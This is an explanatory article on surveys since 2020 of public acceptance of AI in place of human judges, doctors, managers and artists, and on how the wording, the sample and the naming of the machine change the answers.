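# Public opinion on AI replacing humans in decisions and creative work: the surveys since 2020 and how question framing changes the answers

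## What these surveys ask and who has run them

Since about 2020, polling organisations and university researchers have asked people whether they would accept an artificial intelligence (AI) in place of a human judge, doctor, recruiter, official, politician or artist. The answers are hard to reconcile. In *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), a survey by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. In the 2025 edition, which covered a less powerful position, 90% of respondents preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI.

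Part of that gap surely comes from the jobs themselves, since someone fed up with politicians may not be fed up with their manager. But the two polls also differed in wording, year and, slightly, the countries they covered, and any of these can move a percentage. The figures alone don't show how much of the gap reflects what people think about AI in a role and how much comes from the question.

These surveys all try to measure acceptance, meaning how willing respondents say they are to have an AI make a given decision or do a given task. Acceptance is distinct from trust, which is whether people think the AI is reliable, and from actual use. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) cites research on autonomous systems by Michael Horowitz and co-authors, in which people were consistently less willing to use an application themselves than to support a policy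 allowing it.

### Polls, trackers and experiments

A one-off poll gives the share of people who chose an answer to a particular wording on a particular date, so the safest comparisons are those within the same poll. In 2021, for instance, IE University asked the same people whether they would rather have a human or an AI make each of several decisions. About a third of Europeans chose the AI for welfare payments or a work visa, and a quarter chose it for a mortgage. The wording was otherwise the same, so the difference at least partly reflects the decisions themselves.

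A tracking poll repeats a question so that researchers can measure change. Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026), an American research organisation, has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves them more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021 and 52% in June 2026. But the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, and later versions dropped the explanation. A strict comparison therefore starts in December 2022, at 38%. The 2021 and 2022 shares are close either because the new wording made little difference or because its effect cancelled out a real shift in opinion. The question measures general mood, not whether people would accept an AI in a given job.

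Annual surveys do not always repeat the same questions. IE University has published *European Tech Insights* every year since 2019. In the first edition, a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. That 25% is not directly comparable with the 51% from 2021 because the two figures come from different questions.

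Most trackers are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same questions at a later date. Others survey the same people again, which shows who changed their mind as well as the net change. In both designs, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, the wording must stay identical and the question must keep a similar place in the questionnaire. Changing how the survey is conducted can also disturb a trend. When Pew moved from telephone interviews to online surveys, between about 2014 and 2020, results shifted more on sensitive topics and on questions where people had volunteered a "don't know" to the interviewer than on others.

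Researchers use survey experiments to measure the effect of a question's wording. *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024), from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, describes the simplest kind, the split-ballot experiment. Researchers divide the sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* gives an example. In January 2019 the Center asked half of its respondents whether plenty of jobs were available in their area and the other half whether plenty of good jobs were. In the first group 60% said yes, compared with 48% in the second.

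Respondents see one version or the other at random, so the two halves should resemble each other in age, politics and everything else, apart from random variation. If their answers differ by more than that variation allows, the wording caused the difference. For a single percentage *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 points for 1,000 people and a *p* of one half. For the difference between two halves of 500 people each, the variances add, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 6 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 split in half will therefore miss small wording effects. A three-point gap exceeds the margin only when the poll has roughly 4,300 people or more in total.

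A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question or task is described while the underlying issue stays the same. In 2005, for example, Pew Research Center found 51% in favour of letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", and 44% in favour of letting doctors help such patients to commit suicide. Both descriptions refer to the same act, so the difference is a framing effect. Different answers about "jobs" and "good jobs" are not a framing effect, because a respondent may think good jobs are scarcer. In questions about AI, it is easy to change the issue without noticing. Calling the same software "an algorithm" in one version and "AI" in the other tests a frame, but an AI that advises a doctor and an AI that replaces one are separate proposals.

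Many experiments on AI use a vignette, a short description of a situation that respondents are asked to judge. The researcher randomly varies one detail and keeps the rest the same. Pew Research Center did this with an imaginary election of a million voters. When one ineligible person had voted, 41% of respondents called it a major problem, compared with 69% when 10,000 had. A vignette about AI might describe a bank refusing a loan, where a loan officer makes the decision in one version and a computer program makes it in the other.

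### Who answers

Random assignment only divides up people who are already in the survey. How those people were recruited determines whether the percentages apply to anyone else.

In a probability sample, researchers draw respondents at random from the population. In the United States, they usually pick addresses at random from a list of nearly every home in the country and write to invite people to join a standing panel that answers surveys online. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who arrive through advertisements, reward websites or their own sign-up. The pollster then sets quotas or weights the answers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can correct imbalances in the traits the pollster measures, but it may not correct for whatever leads people to sign up for paid surveys.

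Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measures the size of the problem, at least for factual questions. It compares three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, all surveyed online in 2021, with nearly 30,000 American adults in total. Pew checked their answers to 28 questions, on subjects such as voting and health, against government data. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of questions, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points.

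The Center traced much of the error in opt-in samples to "bogus respondents", who make little effort and tend to say yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Such respondents can greatly inflate the acceptance rate in a survey that asks "would you accept an AI doing this?"

The Center runs one of the probability panels it tested, although earlier studies by other teams pointed the same way. The comparison also used facts on record as benchmarks. No official figure exists for the share of people who would accept an AI judge, so the 5.8 points may not apply to questions of opinion. All three probability panels also overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, because people who join panels are unusually engaged in civic life.

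A newer worry is that chatbots are filling in the questionnaires. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that found probable non-human text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its lead author, Andrew Gordon, thinks the flagged answers came from older scripted bots, because the answers were poor and real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon works for Prolific, a survey company that paid for the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects that outsiders cannot check the detector because Prolific has not released it.

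An unrepresentative sample does less harm to a wording experiment than to a poll. If volunteers are unusually fond of technology, both halves of a split ballot are equally fond of it, so the gap between their answers still shows how the wording affected those volunteers. But the level of support in either half is an unreliable estimate for the whole population, and so is the gap if technology enthusiasts react to the wording differently from everyone else.

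### Who asks, and who pays

Pew Research Center is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder, according to the acknowledgments in the Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. The Center runs its AI surveys on its own probability panel, the American Trends Panel. In February 2026, 5,119 panel members answered the survey for the Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

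Eurobarometer is the European Union's long-running series of opinion polls. The European Commission orders and pays for its surveys on AI and automation, and contractors interview people in every member state.

IE University's Center for the Governance of Change runs *European Tech Insights*. The 2021 report names no outside sponsor. Its respondents came from opt-in panels that the commercial company Netquest and its affiliates had recruited through social media, direct mail and referrals.

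In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *How do people feel about AI?*, a nationally representative survey, in 2023. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up and funds the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Turing, the national institute for data science and AI, gets most of its funding from public money.

Academic teams run most of the experiments, usually on research grants and with respondents from a commercial panel. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg worked with the panel company Dynata. They first defined AI for respondents, giving self-driving cars, medical data and factory automation as examples, then asked about AI at work, in policing and in war, shuffling the order for each person. The definition gives respondents roughly the same idea of AI, though the examples may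 influence their answers.

Sponsors matter because they can choose the topics, and those with an interest in the results can publish only the convenient ones. Dreksler and colleagues cite evidence for this from medicine, where industry funding is associated with conclusions that favour industry. They advise reading the question wording and the full breakdown of answers before the press release.

### How much research there is, and what it leaves out

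That advice comes from the fullest review of the field so far, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British AI policy research organisation, published in January 2025. The review draws on AI SHARE, a database that a Purdue University laboratory built with partners at other American universities. The database holds 1,872 questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Of these studies, 189 surveyed the general public, and 174 of those had academic authors.

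About 75% of the questions were put only to people in the Global North, and less than 10% only to people in the Global South. The United States alone accounts for 31% and the United Kingdom for 10%. Some of this imbalance arises because Dreksler and colleagues collected only questions available in English, but they note that a separate review by Tahaei and co-authors found the same neglect of the Global South.

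Sampling is also weak. Among 112 studies, 43% used online samples without quotas or adjustments, 39% made some effort to balance the sample, and 18% used probability samples. Of the questions, 88% ask what people know or judge to be the case, and only 7% ask about behaviour. Only 17% of the publications included their raw data, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis for most of them.

Few good surveys track public opinion on AI over time. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, knew of no comprehensive, long-running one in the United States, where Pew Research Center's yearly question covers only a small part of the topic. Germany had a better one from 2020 to 2024, when the MeMo:KI project asked a thousand people a month, among other things, in which areas AI should be used. Several British government surveys also repeated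 questions on AI, but one ran from 2019 to 2022 and another from 2021 to 2023, and neither is long enough to show much of a trend.

### Algorithm aversion, and the arrival of ChatGPT

Many of these surveys build on an older finding from psychology. In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered evidence that simple statistical formulas often predicted outcomes at least as well as trained clinicians, but professionals were slow to adopt them. In the mid-2010s Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reluctance algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including errors, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

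The term has since widened and now usually means the tendency to reject a decision or advice from a machine that would be accepted from a person. The tendency is not universal. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published experiments in which people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, and the same year Noah Castelo and co-authors found that the aversion depends on the task. Under this definition, if 70% of respondents reject an AI parole officer, that is not by itself evidence of algorithm aversion, because the same people might have rejected a human officer's decision too.

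For most of this history, surveys asked about a formula or a piece of software that respondents had never knowingly used. In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with an internet connection type a request in ordinary language and get back an essay, a poem or working code. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, music or code. After its release, respondents may have pictured something different when a questionnaire mentioned "AI" than they would have a year earlier. This complicates any comparison of answers from before and after the release, including one by Swiss researchers who surveyed the public at both times.

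## Choosing the decision to ask about

"Would you accept AI making decisions?" is a poor survey question because respondents have to guess which decisions the pollster means. If one person pictures a spam filter and another a criminal court, their answers on the same scale are about different decisions.

People's acceptance of AI varies widely depending on which decision the question names. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Using AI to create work schedules averaged 5.70, while letting it determine criminal sentences without human review averaged 1.85. A general finding that Americans are for or against AI decisions may therefore mostly reflect which decision the question brought to mind.

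Researchers have proposed several features of a task that might explain the spread: how objective it seems, how serious its consequences are, whether it calls for moral judgement, and whether people have already seen machines do it. These features overlap a good deal. Sentencing has serious consequences, calls for moral judgement, and is something few people have seen a computer do, so its low rating alone can't show which feature puts people off.

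### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, call a task objective if it involves facts that people can count or measure, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. Their participants saw data analysis and giving directions as objective, and hiring employees or recommending romantic partners as subjective. The researchers suggest that people think machines have logic but lack feeling and intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks where humans rely on those.

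Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a test that used four Facebook advertisements, each offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of viewers clicked on the human adviser and 0.5% on the algorithm. For finance, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. In a follow-up with two advertisements for algorithmic dating advice, people clicked more on the one that said objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose a date.

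Clicks measure behavior, so they avoid the gap between what people say and what they would use, but they are still an odd measure of acceptance. About 98% of viewers did not click even the most popular advertisement, and curiosity may explain some of the clicks. Facebook's software also chooses who sees each advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed.

The online lab experiments, with just over 1,400 participants in all, come closer to a survey. In one, participants predicted a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some first read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, while others read that feelings and intuition drive prices. The first group scored 0.41 on the researchers' index of reliance on the algorithm, and the second scored 0.22. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

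All the participants were forecasting the same index, so this looks like a framing effect, unless some of them took the description as new information about how markets work. Either way, a clause that sounds like neutral background can change people's answers. A pollster who writes that an AI "analyses thousands of past cases" before deciding on parole makes the decision sound more objective.

*When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020), a Journal of Marketing press release, describes experiments with over 3,000 participants. People tended to prefer an AI's recommendation when they cared about how well a product worked, and a person's when they cared about the sensory experience. That fits Castelo's findings, though choosing a product is very different from sentencing a defendant.

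### Moral decisions and serious consequences

Castelo and his co-authors also found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms when the stakes were higher. Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, reported nine studies of high-stakes decisions about driving, parole, medicine and war.

Their first study had 242 participants from the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and the other half read that an autonomous computer program would. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for the driver or program to make the decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether someone should forbid it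 from doing so. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

The midpoint of that scale is 3. If Bigman and Gray had asked only about the program, they would have found mild disapproval. The result is striking mostly because people so readily accept a human driver, so the choice of whether to include a human for comparison matters a great deal.

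The researchers' explanation is that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both reason and feel, which machines seem to lack. People were still averse to machines making moral decisions when told that the machine's decision had turned out well. They were less averse when the machine was limited to an advisory role. Greater expertise also reduced the aversion, but only when the researchers made the machine's advantage especially obvious.

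Other researchers attribute people's objections to how they expect a machine to reason. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue that consumers object to algorithms because they are concerned about maximisation, meaning the pursuit of the best total outcome at the expense of other values. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, from the University of Kent, covers four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with 2,604 participants. Participants expected artificial moral advisers to be utilitarian, that is, to favour the greatest good overall, and distrusted advisers that were. If that is right, people will respond less favourably to a vignette in which an AI judge weighs costs and benefits than to one in which it applies a rule, even if both reach the same verdict.

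Bigman and Gray chose dilemmas that directly affect human life, so their studies can't separate the moral character of a decision from its seriousness. To find out which matters, researchers need to ask about both serious decisions that pose little moral dilemma, such as reading a medical scan, and moral questions with modest stakes, such as whether to report a colleague's small expenses fraud.

People do not always reject AI for serious decisions, either. For *In AI We Trust?* (2020), Theo Araujo and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam surveyed a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands, using scenarios from the media, health and justice in which either an AI or a human expert made the decision. Respondents worried about the risks of automated decisions in general and had mixed views of their fairness and usefulness. When judging the specific decisions, however, they often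 rated the AI as highly as the human expert, or higher.

The Dutch result doesn't flatly contradict Bigman and Gray, because someone could judge a machine's decision fair or useful and still think machines shouldn't be allowed to make such decisions at all. But the result does mean that general unease about automated decisions is a bad guide to how people will judge a particular one.

### Whether people have seen a machine do it

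Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues found the effect of familiarity more or less by accident in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018). They asked 98 Mechanical Turk workers whether computers or humans should make the decision in each of 18 scenarios, including criminal sentencing. Support for computers was highest for tasks such as choosing a vehicle's following distance or picking which advertisements consumers see. Those seemed to be the tasks people might already have heard of computers doing.

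The researchers ran the survey twice more and asked how much people had heard about, or experienced, computers doing each task. In the first repeat, with 98 people, more familiarity went with a stronger preference for the computer in 16 of the 18 scenarios. In the second, with 100 people, the link was statistically significant in only 7. Age made no difference to people's preferences, and no personality or political scale was consistently linked to them. It also didn't matter whether a human could override the computer, which is surprising because people in other studies seem to care a lot about human control.

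Preference might lead to familiarity, since people who like computers may read more about them. To test the causal direction, Kramer's team used kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but unsuitable donors swap donors with each other. Few participants knew anything about how these work. Across two studies, 177 people responded to six scenarios, read an article about kidney exchanges, and responded again. The article came in four versions. All said that either humans or computers could run an exchange. Some added that computers already do so in places, some that computers are believed to achieve higher success rates, and some both.

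Answers on kidney exchange moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale, while answers on the other scenarios hardly moved. Answering twice therefore probably didn't cause the shift, though some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped for. Surprisingly, the bare article did about as well as the versions with one extra claim, or better. Only the version with both claims shifted answers reliably in each study.

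A further experiment with 154 people suggests why. Participants who imagined a trusted authority telling them that computers already coordinate kidney exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. Those who also imagined being told that there was not enough data to tell whether computers did better than humans moved 0.29 points towards humans. Kramer and colleagues think people may take existing use as a sign that a system works, unless they are told there is too little data to judge. A question that begins "Some hospitals already use AI to…" can therefore act as an argument in favour of AI.

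Eriksson's much larger set of uses shows the same association in 2025. The average experience people reported with each use correlated with its average acceptability at between 0.68 and 0.73. Probably experience makes people more accepting, and people also try what they already find acceptable. Either way, rankings of tasks go out of date as the technology spreads.

### When people prefer the algorithm

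*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people favored algorithms on several tasks, rather than merely resisting them less, including one where Castelo's results would predict strong resistance.

Their participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The measure, weight on advice, is how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

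Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and revises to 153 has a weight on advice of 0.5. Everyone received the same numerical advice, an average of other people's estimates, which the researchers could truthfully describe as coming either from people or from an algorithm.

When 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. When 215 participants forecast the chart positions of songs, it was 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. In the third experiment, 286 participants predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, and how much they would enjoy the other's company. Weight on advice was 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for other people. Logg's team described this last experiment to 119 academic researchers and offered them a bonus for accurate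 predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would favour human advice.

The matchmaking result is hard to reconcile with the Facebook advertisements, where hardly anyone clicked on algorithmic dating advice, but the tasks differed. Logg's participants were guessing the ratings that somebody else would give, and no date of their own depended on the answer. Their human alternative to the algorithm was also weaker. It was a group of 48 anonymous people from an earlier study, whereas the Facebook users were offered a human adviser, whom they may have imagined as an expert.

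Logg's participants also kept the final say, which matters more for survey design. Weight on advice measures how much they relied on the machine's advice, not whether they would accept its decision in place of their own. When participants in a later experiment had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, their preference for the algorithm weakened. It was also weaker among professionals who make forecasts regularly, which made their estimates less accurate.

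So Logg's findings are not evidence that people would accept an AI judge, and Bigman and Gray's are not evidence that people ignore software when estimating something.

### Predicting acceptance from a few features

Most of these experiments cover a handful of tasks, which makes it easy to find a pair of them that supports a theory. Eriksson and colleagues instead listed 100 items, half personal and half organisational. Of these, 20 were about how people treat AI, such as thanking an assistant, and did not involve AI replacing anyone. They recruited through Prolific and matched the sample to the US population on sex, age and political affiliation.

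Each participant saw 12 items at random. For each one they ticked any of five descriptions that applied: it is risky, it creates benefit to someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, it reduces accountability. Then they rated how acceptable it was. For eight of the organisational uses, the average ratings and the share of people ticking each description were:

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
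|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determining criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Making hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
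| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 | 33% | 67% | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| Creating employee work schedules | 5.70 | 13% | 83% | 5% | 15% | 37% |

The researchers then predicted each item's average acceptability from its five percentages. They fitted a regression (a weighted sum of the five) to 99 of the items, used it to predict the remaining one, and repeated this for every item. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability. With only risk and benefit as predictors, the figure fell to 69.6%, so people's objections depend on more than risks and benefits. Perceived benefit mattered most for personal uses, while reduced accountability was a clear factor only for organisational ones.

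The 91.4% score is high, but it applies to averages, and averaging removes the disagreement between people. Differences between items accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings, so the five qualities explain about a third of the total variance in those ratings (91.4% × 36.7%). The rest comes from who is answering, how they read the item, and chance.

The method is also partly circular, because the same people ticked the descriptions and then rated acceptability minutes later. Someone who dislikes an AI judge may tick "risky" for that reason. To address this, Eriksson and colleagues recalculated each item's qualities by averaging the views of people who found the use acceptable with the views of those who didn't, so that approval alone couldn't determine the scores. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variance, which is still substantial but about half the headline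 figure.

The two camps broadly agreed on which uses were risky, with a correlation of 0.69 between their ratings. They agreed least on which uses were beneficial, where the correlation was only 0.20. People may say they see the benefit of a use because they have already accepted it.

The items also differ in wording. Two of the low-rated uses in the table include the phrase "without human review", and the asylum item refers to "relying on" AI, while the fraud and scheduling items refer to "using" it. Some of the gap in ratings between sentencing and scheduling may come from how much each item leaves to AI. That can't explain the whole gap, because using AI to handle customer service requests "without human involvement" scored 5.12.

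The averages are also imprecise, because only about 70 people rated each item. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which would be ordinary on a seven-point scale, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The large gap between sentencing and scheduling is real, but the order of benefits and triage could easily reverse in a new sample.

### Jobs and personal uses

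Predictions like these explain little about why people object. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people recruited through Prolific for their reasons. They asked 100 of them about five jobs an AI might take over and the other 97 about five personal uses of AI, all related to health. For each job or use, participants answered yes or no to "Do you think a technology like this should be developed?", explained their answer, and said what would change their mind.

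The researchers coded yes as 1 and no as −1, so an average of *m* means that a share (1 + *m*)/2 said yes. This gives 59% yes answers for the jobs and 84% for the personal uses. The jobs ranged from 83% for an IT support specialist to 38% for an elementary school teacher, with a telemarketer at 63% and a lawyer at 52%. Among the personal uses, a meal-planning tool got 93% and a medical advice tool 67%. With about 100 people per group, figures near 50% have a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

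Each AI in the job group took over a whole occupation, while those in the personal group mostly offered suggestions the user could ignore. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are stricter about work than about private life, since the difference could also reflect whether the AI replaced someone.

People's reasons also vary in kind. In most answers, people weighed costs and benefits, such as saved time or wider access to advice. In others, they appealed to a rule, such as "human interaction is better". Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in 91% of explanations for the IT specialist. Rules appeared in 30% of explanations for the teacher, the highest share of any use. Across all uses, people who appealed to a rule were less likely to want the technology developed. An AI model sorted the answers into these types, and the researchers checked its sorting against 100 answers sorted by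 human annotators. A better product probably won't persuade someone who thinks children need a human teacher, so a survey that records only the percentage opposed leaves out useful information.

Mun and colleagues also asked "would you use its service?", and willingness to use an AI was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than support for developing it. Although 63% wanted the AI telemarketer developed, only 46% would use it. For the other four jobs, slightly more people would use the AI than thought it should exist. For the personal uses, fewer would use it than thought it should exist, in line with Horowitz's finding on autonomous systems.

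### Two national and international pictures

Support for AI also varies by task in larger surveys with better samples. In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 US adults on whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities, for its report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About three-quarters wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about two-thirds in developing new medicines. But about two-thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three-quarters wanted none in advising people about their faith in God.

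The pattern fits Castelo's account, since the popular uses involve large amounts of data and the unpopular ones involve feelings and belief. It also fits the idea that people accept uses they are familiar with, because computers have forecast the weather for decades. But "role" is vague. Someone who supports a small role for AI in developing medicines may be imagining a chemist with better software, so we can't tell from these figures how many people would accept an AI in place of the chemist.

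The 2025 trust survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, asked about government use of AI without naming any decisions. The question, described in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), listed six outcomes and asked how confident people were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI would achieve them. On average across countries, 43% were confident (a score of 6 or more) that services would be better tailored to individual needs, and 42% that costs would be lower. Fewer were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas (37%), that treatment would be fair (35%), that agencies would be open about their use of AI (34%) or that they would protect personal data (32%).

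These answers concern trust more than acceptance. A person could doubt that the government will use AI fairly and still prefer AI to the present system, or expect it to lower costs and still oppose it. The answers roughly indicate that people expect more trouble from governments' behavior than from the technology's limits.

The OECD reports that 35% of people were confident of none of the six outcomes and labels them "very skeptical". But it counts only scores of 6 or higher as confident, so a person who chose the neutral 5 for every outcome falls into the same group as one who chose 0 for every outcome. Neutral and "don't know" answers together reached 25% on some items. The same result could be reported much more positively as about 65% of people being confident of at least one outcome.

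An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, came closer to naming a specific decision by asking about AI that helps process and approve applications for social programmes. About 40% thought this was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain.

### Writing the list of decisions

The safest course is to ask about several decisions, each described concretely enough that respondents picture the same thing. Respondents could take "AI in justice" to mean scheduling hearings or passing sentence. "An AI decides whether a prisoner gets parole, and no person reviews the decision" is much less ambiguous.

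The decisions should also allow useful comparisons. To learn whether stakes matter, researchers need pairs that differ in little else, such as an AI approving a €500 loan and an AI approving a €50,000 loan. Phrases like "without human review" should appear in every item or in none, unless the researchers want to test their effect.

How many decisions to include depends on the purpose. The Swiss surveys conducted before and after ChatGPT's release used seven scenarios, few enough to measure each one well, while another study covered 940 occupations. A long list covers more tasks, but unless the sample is huge, the estimate for each task is imprecise.

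Each item should say who is affected. "Using AI to determine eligibility for government benefits" could prompt one respondent to think as a taxpayer and another as a claimant. "An AI decides whether you receive unemployment benefit" puts every respondent in the claimant's position, and a split ballot with "you" in one half and "applicants" in the other would show how much that changes the answers. Some roles involve three parties. A pupil, a parent and a teacher who loses a job may all see an AI teacher differently, and Mun's participants often said job losses would change their minds.

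Averaging the items into a single "acceptance of AI" score hides most of these differences. The eight uses in Eriksson's table have a mean of 3.5, on the unacceptable side of the scale's midpoint of 4. Replacing sentencing and asylum with two other items from the same study, help with office tasks (5.88) and automatic grocery orders (5.74), raises the mean to 4.5, on the acceptable side, without any change in respondents' opinions. Anyone who publishes such an average should also report the items, the highest and lowest figures, and the share of respondents who accepted each item.

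## Choosing the word for the machine

A survey designer has to choose what to call the machine that would make the decisions. The same software could reasonably be called an "algorithm", a "computer program", an "automated system" or "AI". Respondents usually learn little else about it, so they may judge it by what the name brings to mind. They probably imagine a body when they read "robot", and may remember a frustrating customer service exchange when they read "chatbot".

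Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) point out in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* that researchers have used many of these names for similar systems. They ran two experiments to test whether the choice of name affects the results.

### What each word brings to mind

In the first experiment, 397 English-speaking adults, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms with no explanation of the system. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements about it, for example that humans could control it or that it had intentions. The average ratings were:

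| Term | Easy to picture | Complex | Controllable | Familiar | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.89 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 2.41 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 3.26 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Automated system | 2.65 | 3.19 | 3.64 | 3.46 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Computer | 4.19 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 4.34 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 2.91 | 3.51 | 3.91 | 3.80 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
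| Decision support system | 2.05 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.55 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
| Machine learning | 2.15 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
| Robot | 3.46 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 2.54 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.43 | 3.68 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Technical system | 2.50 | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.54 | 1.74 | 3.88 |

The term accounted for 44% of the variance in familiarity, 36% in how easily people could picture what it described, 18% in competence, 14% each in controllability and human-likeness, and 11% in complexity. "Artificial intelligence" got the highest rating for human-likeness, above "robot", but its rating of 2.39 was still on the disagreeing side of the scale. People also thought AI was more capable than an algorithm. They thought it was more complex than a computer or an automated system, but not reliably more complex than an algorithm.

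These ratings date from before ChatGPT, and what people picture when they hear a word can change. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the metaphors people use for AI and found that warm, human-like ones had quickly become more common. People who thought of AI as a "friend" or an "assistant" also tended to trust it more.

### When the name changes people's judgements

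Langer's participants also rated whether the machine they had read about would be worse or better than a human at 13 tasks, including predicting the weather, evaluating job interviews and making medical diagnoses. The name made no significant difference. On a five-point scale, ratings for the other nine terms differed from those for "artificial intelligence" by at most 0.14 points, with a margin of error of just under 0.3. The task mattered far more, with ratings for predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness 1.8 points apart. The researchers suspect that the explicit comparison with a human led people to think of every term as "not a human".

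The second experiment dropped that comparison. It reused two descriptions from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, the decision-maker assigns a factory employee called Chris to check a machine component, based on data about past breakdowns. In the other, the decision-maker evaluates Chris's performance at a call centre by analysing the content and tone of his calls. Each of 622 people read one description, with either "a manager" or one of six machines as the decision-maker, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair this was for Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well.

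| Decision-maker | Call centre: fairness | Call centre: trust | Factory: fairness | Factory: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
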